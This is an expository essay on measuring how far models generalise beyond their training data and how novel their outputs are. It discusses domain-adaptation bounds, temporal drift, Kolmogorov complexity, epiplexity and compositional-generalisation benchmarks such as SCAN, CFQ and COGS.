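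Another reply is that "interpolation" means interpolation in a simpler space that the network has learned. Suppose the training points all lie on a circle. Their convex hull is a polygon, and a new point on the circle between two of them falls outside it, because the polygon's sides cut across the inside of the circle. If we describe each point by its angle instead, the new point lies between its neighbours, and predicting it is interpolation, even though the learner and the data are the same.

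Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, looked for such a description in small image classifiers whose last hidden layer represented each image as 128 numbers. Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress these into a few numbers and reconstruct them, then ran the classifier on the reconstruction. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy, and most test images were inside the convex hull of the training images in that compressed space.

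This is compatible with Yousefzadeh's finding that every test image was outside the hull even in a trained network's 64-number layer, just as a point on the circle can be outside the polygon and between its neighbours in angle. Balestriero and colleagues distrust compression as a way to measure extrapolation. Each corner of a cube in many dimensions is outside the hull of the others, but they found that eight popular methods of drawing such data in two dimensions didn't preserve this property. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression is better supported than a drawing because the classifier still works on the compressed data, though the compressed space isn't necessarily the only correct one to use.

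Bonnasse-Gahot also found that distance to the nearest training example was generally a much better predictor of a correct answer than being inside the hull. The two could be compared because, with 16 numbers per image, about half of the test images were inside the hull. The more accurate networks depended more on distance. This supports the sceptics' view that models do well close to their training data, though only for small classifiers of digits and photographs.

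"Interpolation" can also mean failing to find the rule that generated the data. Suppose the training data are the pairs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). One learner concludes that y = x and another that y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2). Both fit the data perfectly, but at x = 10 the first predicts 10 and the second predicts 730. If the true rule is y = x, the first learner is right at any distance from the data, while the second is wrong even at x = 1.5, which is inside the hull. Any test point is equally far from the data for both learners, so we can't use that distance to determine which one generalises.

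### Distance relative to a learner

It may be more useful to ask how far apart two distributions are than how far one point is from the data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a spam filter that learns from many people's email and then has to work for a new user. They call the training side the source and the new user's side the target. The filter picks a rule h from a class H of rules it is able to represent. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of samples, every rule in the class satisfies

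ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ D + 4√[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

On the left is the rule's error rate on the target, and ε_S(h) is its error rate on the source.

D is the distance between the source and the target. Any two rules in H disagree on some fraction of source emails and some fraction of target emails. D is twice the largest difference between these two fractions for any pair of rules, so ½ D is that largest difference. Calculating D doesn't require emails labelled as spam or not spam, because it depends only on whether the rules agree with each other.

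The square-root term accounts for the error in estimating D from m unlabelled emails on each side, and it shrinks as m grows. The letter v is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. A more flexible learner has a larger v, so it needs more emails to keep this term small.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single rule in the class can achieve. Suppose two users receive identical emails, but each wants exactly what the other considers spam. D is then zero, but any email a rule classifies correctly for one user is misclassified for the other, so λ is 1 and the bound is uninformative. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also notes that bringing the distributions closer together may not help if no rule works well on both.

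To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. This rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most ½ D, and their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, apart from the sampling term. If a filter has a source error of 5%, ½ D is 10 percentage points and λ is 4 points, then with unlimited samples its error for the new user is at most 19%.

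D depends on the class of rules, so the same change can be large for one learner and zero for another. Suppose the source photographs were taken at noon and the target photographs at dusk, with the same animals in the same poses. For a learner that can use only the animals' outlines, D is zero, because the outlines are equally common in both sets and any two of its rules therefore disagree equally often on each. Another learner can use only brightness, and its rules include "brighter than 40%" and "brighter than 60%". These two rules disagree on every picture between 40% and 60%. If all the dusk pictures are in that range and none of the noon ones are, ½ D is 1, the largest value possible. The classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow had learned a similar rule.

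A test can therefore be far from the training data for a network and close for a person, or the other way round. Ben-David and colleagues suggest estimating a related distance for a class H by training a classifier from that class to tell source examples from target examples. The distance is zero if the classifier does no better than guessing, and at its maximum if it never makes a mistake. There is no comparable way to list the rules a person can represent.

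The bound is also only an upper limit, so a large D removes the guarantee, but the learner may still do well. For very flexible learners, the bound guarantees almost nothing even when D is small. With a VC dimension of a billion and a billion unlabelled examples from each side, the square-root term alone is about 26, and an error rate can't exceed 1.

### How accuracy changes with distance

Researchers studying language models mostly use cruder measures of distance, such as time. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) split three large collections of web text by year, starting in 2013. They trained a separate model with 411 million weights on each year and tested each model on every year. They measured loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the words that come next. Text from some years may be harder for any model to predict, so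 they subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year.

This excess loss grew smoothly as the gap between training year and test year widened. It grew faster when the test text was later than the training text, as it is for every model in use. But some of the difference between years comes from how the text was collected. In 2017, when the organisation that gathers the web pages widened its coverage, the number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two.

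The subtraction matters because raw accuracy can change over time with the difficulty of the questions as well as their distance from the training data. Thomas and colleagues also tested two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, on questions from different dates, without a comparison model trained on each year. As the questions got more recent, both models became worse at predicting which papers a scientific article cites and better at answering questions about the news.

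Researchers can also change the distance on purpose. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked documents by their similarity to the questions in a set of benchmarks, trained a simple classifier to recognise documents in the top tenth, and kept the 10% of the text that the classifier scored highest. Models trained on better-matched text did better on the target tasks. This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that nearness to the training data helps, but it doesn't show whether people would benefit less from similar preparation.

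Answering that requires giving people the same test, as *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) does. The researchers collected successive edits of the Wikipedia paragraphs used in reading tests and measured how similar each version was to the text in a model's training data. They sorted the versions into ten groups by similarity and compared the model's accuracy across the groups, leaving out questions it could answer without the paragraph. They then gave people passages from the same groups. An edit that simply makes a paragraph confusing should lower people's accuracy too, so if only the model does worse, distance from its training data is a more likely cause.

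*FreqBLiMP* (2026) shows why this check is needed. It tests whether models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones as the words become rarer. Three native English speakers judged 720 pairs of sentences. On the sentence types where models had done worse with rarer words, the speakers' accuracy also fell, from 97.7% with common words to 87.7% with the rarest. They declined to decide on 32.5% of the rarest pairs, up from 15.6%, and more often gave unknown words as the reason.

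On the same types of sentence, the accuracy of nine models fell by an average of 6.7 percentage points between the common and the rarest words. When the researchers kept only the pairs on which at least two of the three speakers supported the intended answer, the drop was 4.2 points. Removing the doubtful sentences therefore eliminated more than a third of the apparent failure. The remaining drop might reflect a real weakness in the models, but it isn't evidence that they do worse than people, who also had trouble with rare words. Three speakers are also very few, and the researchers caution against directly comparing the levels of human and model accuracy, since they come from different sets of responses.

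*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of people and models on unfamiliar material, using pictures. Blurred and noisy pictures are common on the web, so the paper uses six artificial distortions designed to be new even to models trained on web images. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with geometric shapes. On a standard measure of distance between sets of images, the test is about 70 from LAION, a huge collection of web images, compared with about 40 for an older test with ordinary distortions.

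Nineteen students made a total of 11,400 classifications in a laboratory, sorting distorted pictures into 16 categories. They had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and could earn a bonus for accuracy. People had beaten the models in earlier tests of this kind, but here the best models matched or beat the best people. If "models generalise worse" means that they do worse than people on pictures far from their training data, this result is evidence against that claim, at least for recognising objects at a glance.

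But the choice of distortions affects whether people or models score higher. Li and colleagues chose theirs partly by trying them on models, and set the strongest level so that either people or one particular model did no better than chance. They also treat the models' low scores as one sign that the pictures are far from the training data. This is a reasonable way to choose a hard test, but it would be circular to then use that distance to explain the low scores.

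Their figure of 70 doesn't have this problem, but it comes from comparing one network's representations of the images, and the students may have found the same pictures more strange or less strange than the network did. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) instead compares 31 vision models with people on distorted images, using what it calls a human-centred spectrum. A scale centred on people has the opposite drawback, since a distortion that people find strange may be common in a model's training data.

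## Measuring how much information an output adds

The distorted pictures in *LAION-C* are far from the training data, but few people would call them creative. People expect a creative output to contain something its sources lacked. If we could measure the information in an output and subtract what its sources supplied, the remainder would measure novelty for both people and models. Mathematicians have two standard measures of information, but using either to judge creativity leads to conclusions that hardly anyone would accept.

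Claude Shannon's theory of 1948 measures how hard it is to predict what a source will produce. An example from the blog post *Algorithmic Information Theory (Interestingness Part 1)*, by kothasuhas, is a source with four possible messages, whose probabilities are ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛. If we label them 0, 10, 110 and 111, the average label is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits long. That equals the entropy of the source,

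H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

and no set of labels that keeps a stream of messages readable has a lower average.

The mutual information I(X; W) is the average number of bits by which learning X lowers the entropy of W. Let W be some facts about the world, X a model's training text and Y the model's output. If the output depends on those facts only by way of the text, then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

By the data processing inequality, a model's output from processing old astronomical tables can't carry more information about a comet than the tables did, no matter how the model processes them.

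The inequality applies equally to a mathematician who works for a year without outside information, yet mathematicians get new knowledge out of old axioms, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. It therefore doesn't prove that models can't create anything. The paper also mentions AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules of chess and learned to play better than any human by playing against itself, although by Shannon's measure it learned almost nothing.

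### Novelty as the length of a program

Entropy describes a source, but we usually want to judge a single output. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces a string x, and its definition needs no probabilities. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed amount, because we can always add an interpreter for one language to the front of a program written in another. The conditional version, K(x | D), is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given D as input. If D is a model's training data, K(x | D) is a natural definition of the novelty of x.

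This definition correctly assigns very little novelty to copied text. Suppose D contains ten trillion characters. A program can reproduce a whole chapter of D from the chapter's starting point, which takes about 43 bits to specify, and its length.

Random noise, however, gets the highest score. Almost no sequence of a million coin flips can be produced by a program much shorter than the sequence itself, whatever D contains. English text compresses to roughly one bit per character, so a novel of 500,000 characters has at most about half the novelty of a million coin flips.

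The definition also gives almost no credit for hard thinking. The follow-up post by kothasuhas, *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, describes a program that goes through all finite strings in order and checks each one with Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. This short program eventually produces all the mathematics that Lean can verify. We can aim it at a single theorem by adding the statement and making the program stop at the first valid proof. If a proof exists, the program finds one, so

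K(first proof | statement) ≤ c

where c is the length of the search program and is the same for every theorem. Lean's source code is public, so a program that can read D can probably copy the checker from there, which makes c small. By this measure, even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have had since November 2026, need add no more than c bits to the statement.

A mathematician's own proof will rarely be the first in the list, so specifying it takes more bits. The extra bits only record which valid proof the mathematician chose, and a long-winded proof will usually need more of them than an elegant one.

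The search would take far too long in practice. If the shortest proof has 10,000 characters of eight bits each, the program has to try around 2^80,000 strings, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Kolmogorov complexity does not reflect this because it measures only the program's length, not its running time.

### The closure of human knowledge

The same omission affects the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, which Demski describes as everything people could infer by combining what they already know. He also proposes an "inductive closure", which adds whatever people can infer by induction from examples, then everything that follows from those conclusions, and so on. He treats both as ceilings on what future models might achieve, and considers the inductive one higher.

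Neither restricts much unless computation is also limited. Mathematicians have had the standard axioms of set theory since the 1920s, so every theorem that follows from them has been in the deductive closure for about a century. The proof-search program would eventually reach each of these theorems, and no mathematician working from the same axioms can prove anything outside that closure. The closure does exclude facts that require new observations, but a person who makes no observations can't learn those either.

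The inductive closure is even less definite, because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples. If the closure includes the predictions of every rule that fits, it contains contradictions. If it includes only the predictions of the simplest rule, finding that rule again means searching for a shortest program with unlimited time.

Demski's argument therefore needs the claim that models will soon reach parts of the closure that people can't reach with comparable effort. Benson-Tilsen could accept that every future theorem is already in the closure and still deny that models are any good at finding the interesting ones.

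### Separating structure from noise

A better measure would exclude noise and account for how much work a computation needs. Koppel's "sophistication" (1988) excludes noise. The standard example is cream mixing into coffee. The cup is easy to describe when the cream sits on top and when the coffee is an even brown, but in between it is full of swirls. Kolmogorov complexity is high even for the evenly mixed cup, because a complete description has to list the random position of every drop.

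The sophistication of a string x is the length of the shortest description of a set in which x is a typical member. A member is typical if giving its position in a list of the set is close to the shortest way to pick it out. A million coin flips are typical of the set of all million-bit strings, which takes only a few words to describe, so their sophistication is low.

Nobody can prove that a particular string is highly sophisticated. Finzi and colleagues explain that, by a theorem of Gregory Chaitin, any given system of axioms has a limit above which it can't prove a particular string's sophistication. That limit is often no more than a few thousand bits, while large AI models store terabytes. The measure also still allows unlimited computing time, so an encrypted message counts as simple if its text is simple, even for someone who could never find the key.

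Simply adding a time limit doesn't work, because the description of the structure can then be a general-purpose interpreter with a timer. If a string has a short program, the interpreter can run that program to produce the string. The same interpreter works for every string, so every string gets the same low score.

Finzi and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring a random variable X, such as a whole dataset drawn from some source, instead of a single string. They consider every program P that can, within T steps, both generate samples and compute the probability P(x) of any string x. Such a program gives a description of the data in two parts. The first is the program itself, which takes |P| bits. The second is the data, encoded with shorter labels for the strings that P makes more probable, which takes log₂(1/P(X)) bits on average. The best program is the one with the shortest total:

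P* = the P that minimises |P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

Its two parts are the epiplexity S_T(X) = |P*|, which measures structure, and the time-bounded entropy H_T(X) = E[log₂(1/P*(X))], which measures unpredictability.

The table shows how this works with invented figures for a million bits of data.

| Program | Program length (bits) | Encoded data (bits) | Total (bits) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
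| Treats all strings as equally likely | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | Short |
| Simulates the underlying process exactly | 5,000 | 500,000 | 505,000 | Long |
| Applies many approximate rules | 50,000 | 600,000 | 650,000 | Short |

If the observer has time to run the exact simulation, that simulation has the lowest total and the epiplexity is 5,000 bits. If not, the approximate rules have the lowest total and the epiplexity rises to 50,000 bits. An observer with less computing time may therefore have more to learn from the same data.

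### A million bits from a 128-bit seed

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. Suppose it stretches 128 bits into a million. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most 128 bits, because the seed determines the whole output. The Kolmogorov complexity of any one output is at most about 128 bits plus the length of the generator. But without the seed, or enough computing power to try all 2^128 possible seeds (about 3.4 × 10^38), no one can tell the output from coin flips.

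Let ε be the largest advantage that any program within the time limit has in telling the two apart. Finzi and colleagues prove that for n bits of output,

n − 2 − nε < H_T ≤ n + c and S_T ≤ c + nε

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n. If ε is 2^−64, then nε is about 5 × 10^−14 and we can ignore it. The time-bounded entropy is then at least about 999,998 bits and the epiplexity is no more than a constant, so the output counts as almost pure noise. The theorem is about generators with longer and longer seeds, so these figures only illustrate it.

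The proof relies on probabilities adding up to 1, which means a model can give high probability to only a small share of all million-bit strings. A model that gave high probability to the generator's outputs could therefore be used to tell them from coin flips, which contradicts the assumption. The total description can't be much longer than n bits, so almost none of those bits are left to describe structure.

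A deterministic program has thus added nearly 999,872 bits of unpredictability to the seed, which would be impossible under Shannon's measure. Aaronson's *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* similarly states that a deterministic system has only pseudorandomness, so we seem to need a version of Kolmogorov complexity that limits computing resources. But a limit on running time alone wouldn't change the result here, because the generator is fast as well as short. Epiplexity gives a different answer because its programs must compute the probability of an output without having the seed.

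A time limit also changes the result of the proof-search example, because the search is far too slow. kothasuhas expects the best program for mathematics to be a longer one that stores the patterns mathematicians reuse most. That seems right, but kothasuhas did not measure it.

### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues restrict the search to neural networks. They measure what a network has learned by how much its predictions improve during training, because counting the bits in its weights would overstate it, especially if the network is large and has seen little data.

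At each training step, they record how many bits the current network needs to encode the next example. They subtract the number the fully trained network would need, then add up the differences. The total is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 8 bits per token to 4 over a million tokens, the area is a triangle of ½ × 4 × 1,000,000 = 2 million bits. On coin flips the loss never falls, and on 010101… it falls almost at once, so both areas are close to zero.

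This method is a heuristic. A more rigorous method trains a student network on data that a teacher network generates, and adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions at each step. It yields an actual program with a known running time, but usually takes 2 to 10 times as long as the heuristic. The heuristic's estimates are typically several times larger, although the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

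Finzi and colleagues first tried this on cellular automata, in this case rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update together. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours, so eight bits specify a rule. Networks had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. Rule 15 produces repeating patterns, which the networks learned quickly, so it scored low on both structure and unpredictability. Under rule 30 the networks made no progress, and the data counted as pure noise. Under rule 54, which produces patterns that move and collide, the loss kept falling slowly and the epiplexity was high. The programs for these rules differ by at most eight bits and use the same amount of computation, so neither program length nor computation determines how much structure a program creates.

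More computing power can also reduce the measured structure, as the table shows. When the networks had to predict rule 54 after 64 updates, epiplexity at first rose with computing power, presumably because larger networks learned more about how the moving patterns behave. Above a certain amount of computing power, a network that wrote out intermediate rows became the better choice, probably because it had learned to apply the rule step by step, and epiplexity fell abruptly. In theory, the same could happen with chess. A short program could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation, but this would take far too long, and AlphaZero instead relies on a network with tens of millions of parameters.

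Another experiment bears on Benson-Tilsen's argument that text contains the results of thinking but not the process. Finzi and colleagues quote Sutskever's example of a murder mystery. To predict the culprit's name, a model must work it out from the clues, though the author may have picked the murderer first and then invented the clues. The experiment used sequences of eight symbols, generated from a table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another. The network received part of the table and had to predict the sequence. It learned to use the visible probabilities and to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence so far. Its epiplexity was higher when it received part of the table than when it received all or none of it.

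The program that generated the data never estimated anything, so the network had learned a procedure that its source didn't use. This weakens the argument that training on results can't produce the process of thinking. But estimating the frequencies of eight symbols falls far short of forming a new concept, and Benson-Tilsen could object that the experiment's design made the procedure almost inevitable.

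### Structure and success on new tasks

A network that retains more structure from training may have more that it can reuse elsewhere. Finzi and colleagues tested this by training networks on the same chess games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, and the other reversed the order. Computing the final position from the moves is easy, but inferring the moves from the final position is much harder. With enough computing power, the harder format produced both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity.

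The researchers then trained networks from both groups on 50,000 examples of a new task. The two groups did equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the networks trained on the harder format were significantly more accurate at sorting positions into nine classes according to which side was winning and by how much.

The advantage might also come partly from familiarity with the layout. Examples in the position-judging task begin with a position, as do the games in the harder format, whereas the puzzles are sequences of moves. One could test this explanation by rewriting the task in a layout new to both networks.

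Finzi and colleagues also compared five billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale pictures. The text had the most structure, followed by the chess. The pictures contained the most information in total, but more than 99% of it was unpredictable detail in the pixels. The researchers suggest that the difference in structure helps explain why training on text improves performance on so many other tasks, while training on pictures doesn't. The results fit that explanation, but three kinds of data are weak evidence for a general relationship between structure and performance on other tasks. Text also differs from pictures in covering almost every subject that people study.

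They derive a formula for larger datasets from published measurements of how loss falls with more data. For a trillion tokens of text and unlimited computing power, the formula gives about 90 billion bits (11 gigabytes) of structure, about 3% of the total description. The formula is based on the simpler estimation method, so the true figure may be several times lower.

Finzi and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment on choosing training text for language models with 1.3 billion parameters. In that experiment, favouring the kinds of text on which the loss was falling fastest had improved results on seven other tasks. The reanalysis found that it had also raised epiplexity. This is encouraging, though selecting text for rapidly falling loss is already fairly close to selecting it for epiplexity.

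### What the measure leaves open

Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity depends on the observer. The same data can be noise to one learner and structure to another, so comparing people with models would require a time limit and a class of programs for the human brain. It would also require a record of a person's prediction errors over a lifetime of learning, which nobody has made, although the equivalent for a network, its loss curve, is easy to record.

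They also say that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular task, because the structure may be irrelevant to that task. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to markets and counts only the "target-specific structural bits" that a limited learner can get from the data. This makes the measure more relevant to a task, but somebody must choose the target first.

The amount of structure that has been proved to exist is also very small. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, the epiplexity of some random variables grows at least in proportion to log n, where n is their length in bits. For a million bits, log₂ n is about 20, and doubling the length adds 1. The gigabytes of structure in text are therefore an estimate from trained networks, and no one has proved that a much shorter program couldn't do as well within the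 time limit.

The proof of this theorem uses functions with a secret key and relies on a program that stores the key. The proof assumes that no fast learner could work out the key from the data. The formal definition therefore limits the time to run the best program but not the time to find it. Estimates from training runs are closer to what people mean by learning, because they count the training during which a network has to find its structure.

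Finzi and colleagues define a conditional epiplexity S_T(X | m), in which the program can consult something already available, such as a trained model m. They suggest that it might show what further data would help that model most. A single idea isn't a random variable with many samples, so conditional epiplexity doesn't directly measure how novel an idea is to the model.

Whether an idea counts as structure depends on how much other work uses it. Suppose a new mathematical definition takes 500 bits to write down and only one proof uses it. It takes up 500 bits whether we put it in the program or leave it in the data. Finzi and colleagues break ties in favour of the shorter program, so the definition stays in the data and counts as unpredictability, like the coin flips. If it instead shortens a hundred proofs by 50 bits each, putting it in the program adds 500 bits and saves 5,000, so it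 counts as structure.

We could try to score an idea y by how much it shortens the description of a body of work V for an observer who already has m:

gain = MDL_T(V | m) − MDL_T(V | m, y)

Here MDL_T, the minimum description length, is the sum of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy. Under the formal definition, the best program for V could already contain the 500-bit definition even if nobody had thought of it. The gain could then never be much more than 500 bits, however many proofs the definition shortened. So a brilliant short idea would always score low, for much the same reason that a great proof adds little information to its statement.

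A practical version would train two copies of a model on V with the same budget, give the idea to only one, and compare their total description lengths. If the copy without the idea fails to find it, the gain could be the full 5,000 bits. I know of no experiment that has done this for a scientific idea. The idea's effect would have to be large enough to distinguish from the ordinary variation between training runs.

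The observer also must not be the model that had the idea. If a model found a proof on one of a million attempts, a program with access to that model can reproduce the proof from the prompt and the successful attempt's number, which takes about 20 bits to specify. The proof would have almost no novelty relative to that model, and the same would be true of a person's ideas relative to a complete description of their brain.

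Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, do take account of what a learner already knows. They define newly acquired structure as

ΔI = I(A_after; Z | A_before)

where A is the learner's internal state before and after some experience, and Z is whatever the experience could reveal about its environment. They make the choice of Z part of the test. But the data processing inequality also limits ΔI to the information about Z in the new experience, so the mathematician in the locked room scores zero again. When Z isn't available, they recommend the time-limited measure instead.

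Even a correct measure of learnable structure might not measure anything useful. Zhang and Levin use a formula to approximate epiplexity as part of their proposal to define intelligence as the pursuit of "learnable novelty". *Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) proves that this formula can give identical scores to two ways of representing the same inputs, even though a simple classifier works perfectly with one and no better than chance with the other.

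They also trained image networks without labels and then tested how well a simple classifier could use the resulting representations. With one version of the Zhang and Levin objective, the classifier was right on 7.02% of ImageNet pictures. An objective that rewarded predictability reduced the error in predicting the representations by 83.51% instead of 18.56%, but the classifier was right on only 3.30% of pictures. These accuracies are very low, and the criticism applies to an approximation rather than epiplexity itself. Still, the result supports Finzi and colleagues' warning that structure may be irrelevant to the task.

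When an idea first appears, most of the work it might shorten doesn't exist yet. There may also be very little data for it to compress, which is one objection to explaining discovery as compression. In *Interestingness is an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber propose that a task or some data is interesting because of the prospect of better compression later, and argue that past progress can in principle help predict future progress. On that view, calling a new idea interesting is a forecast, which we can check only after people or models have tried to use the idea.

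## Measuring new combinations of known parts

People often describe a new idea as a new combination of old ones. That suggests another measure of novelty, which doesn't depend on what anyone later does with the idea. We can list the parts a learner already knows and test it on combinations it hasn't seen. Researchers call success on such a test compositional generalisation. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks lack this ability and are therefore not plausible models of the mind.

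Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, give a formal definition. A primitive is a part that the experimenter treats as basic, and a rule determines how primitives go together. A combination is a pair (p, r) of some primitives p and a rule r. If P, R and C are the sets of primitives, rules and combinations, a test of compositional generalisation requires

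P_test ⊆ P_train, R_test ⊆ R_train and C_train ∩ C_test = ∅

Every primitive and rule in the test must have appeared in training, but no combination may appear in both.

The standard example is SCAN, a dataset from 2018 in which a network translates commands into actions, such as "walk twice" into WALK WALK. In one version, the training set includes "walk twice", "run twice" and many other commands, but "jump" appears only on its own. The test includes commands such as "jump twice". A learner that has worked out what "twice" does to any verb will answer JUMP JUMP.

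### Scoring the difference between training and test

The definition doesn't measure how different the training and test combinations are. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, propose a way to do this, which they call distribution-based compositionality assessment. They call the basic elements atoms and the combinations compounds. They compare how often each one occurs in training (p) and in the test (q) with the Chernoff coefficient,

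C_α = Σ p^α q^(1−α)

which is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The two measures are

atom divergence D_A = 1 − C_0.5, calculated over atoms

compound divergence D_C = 1 − C_0.1, calculated over compounds

Because compounds have the smaller exponent, D_C depends more on whether a compound occurs in training than on how often it occurs. If one compound makes up 1% of the training set and all of the test set, D_C is 1 − 0.01^0.1 ≈ 0.37. With an exponent of 0.5, it would be 0.9.

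Suppose a language has two verbs, "walk" and "jump", and two modifiers, "twice" and "thrice". The training set contains "walk twice", "walk thrice" and "jump thrice" equally often, and the test set contains only "jump twice". If we count whole commands as compounds, no compound occurs in both sets, so D_C is 1. The table shows the calculation for atoms.

| Atom | Share of training atoms (p) | Share of test atoms (q) | √(pq) |
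|---|---|---|---|
| walk | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| thrice | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| jump | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0.289 |
| twice | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0.289 |

The last column adds up to 0.577, so D_A is about 0.42. Keysers and colleagues want it to be at most 0.02, because otherwise a learner might fail just because it had seen "jump" and "twice" too rarely.

We could lower D_A to 0 and keep D_C at 1 by training on "walk twice" and "jump thrice" and testing on the other two commands. But the training data would then no longer determine the answer. Both examples would fit a rule in which the verb sets the number of repetitions, so a learner could conclude that "jump" always means jumping three times. In the original split, "walk twice" and "walk thrice" rule out this interpretation. A split can therefore have ideal scores and still be unfair to the learner.

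Keysers and colleagues applied the method to SCAN and to CFQ, their own collection of 239,357 questions that a network has to translate into database queries. They searched for splits with a compound divergence of about 0.7 and almost no atom divergence. Three kinds of network scored 97% to 99% on random splits of CFQ, but 15% to 19% on the new splits. On SCAN, accuracy fell from almost 100% to between 1% and 6%. Compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy on CFQ, compared with 11% to 22% for differences in length.

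### People and networks on the same task

These low scores show a gap only if people do better. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) tested people and a network on the same invented language. Words such as "dax" (red), "wif" (green) and "lug" (blue) stood for coloured circles, and three others were functions. "Fep" repeated the preceding colour three times, "blicket" alternated two colours, and "kiki" swapped what came before and after it. So "wif blicket dax kiki lug" meant blue, green, red, green. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and then responded to 10 new instructions.

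People gave exactly the right sequence 80.7% of the time, and the network 82.4%. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people were right 72.5% of the time and the network 77.8%. Both also made similar mistakes, such as translating each word into one circle as if none of the words were functions.

The match is close partly because Lake and Baroni trained the network to make human-like errors at roughly the rate people made them. But in its most systematic training run, the network got every instruction right when it gave its most probable answer instead of sampling one. This counts against Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim, at least for small languages like this one.

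This result doesn't show that the network learns as well as a person from the same experience. The network was trained on 100,000 similar tasks, each with its own randomly generated rules, while people spent an average of 23 minutes on the experiment and had a lifetime of experience with language. Training of this kind also reduced the error rate on SCAN's "jump" test from 99.27% to 0.22%. But the network still failed every time on SCAN commands that needed longer outputs, and on three new sentence structures in another dataset, COGS. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task resembles the training tasks, even if the individual items are new.

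A later experiment in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* supports this. After practising on many tasks, a network correctly handled combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its examples. Like people, it did better when similar examples were grouped together than when they were mixed.

### The variety of the training data

Networks may have failed the earlier tests because the artificial languages were too uniform. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) tested this with COGS, in which a network translates sentences into logical formulas. In training, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects. In the test, they occur as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned." The researchers added other ways of building noun phrases to the training data, but never the tested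 combination. Each row of the table includes the additions from the rows above it.

| Added to the training sentences | Accuracy on the test (%) |
|---|---|
| Only more sentences of the original kinds | 1.7 |
| Phrases such as "a dog eating a bone" as subjects | 6.2 |
| The same kind of phrase as objects | 16.8 |
| Adjectives | 26.0 |
| Relative clauses | 55.4 |
| Plurals | 69.3 |
| More verb tenses | 73.3 |
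| Two invented noun-phrase structures | 92.4 |

Extra sentences made the top row's training set about as large as the largest of the others, so the improvement doesn't come from having more training data. As the researchers had predicted, new verb tenses made no clear difference, because they don't add ways to build a noun phrase. Each new structure probably helps a network learn that all noun phrases are interchangeable.

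They then made 120 versions of SCAN and found the same pattern for single words and for larger structures. Accuracy rose from about 0-3% to roughly 60-90% as they added more items of the tested type. Accuracy also rose with compound divergence (correlations averaged 0.89 to 0.96), whereas Keysers and colleagues had found that accuracy fell as divergence rose.

Both results can be right, because compound divergence measures how different the training and test sets are, not how hard it is to generalise from one to the other. Suppose again that the whole test consists of one compound that makes up 1% of the training set. If researchers add new constructions to the training set until that compound makes up only 0.1% of it, D_C rises from 0.37 to 0.50, even though the test hasn't changed and the learner now has more varied evidence about how the language works.

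Moisio and colleagues also discuss a 2019 argument by Geiger and colleagues that such tests are unfair unless the training data includes examples of each rule applied to each kind of part. They reply that people easily understand sentences whose structure they have never met, so it's reasonable to expect the same of a model. Their reply is plausible, but people have met far more kinds of noun phrase than COGS contains, and Moisio and colleagues did not test people on COGS.

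### Models that have already read most things

Pre-trained models do far better on the old tests. Fu and Liu fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on Keysers's hardest CFQ splits. The models scored 74% to 91% after ordinary training on correct answers. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only completely correct answers raised the average from 81.1% to 83.1% for Llama and from 78.7% to 80.5% for Qwen.

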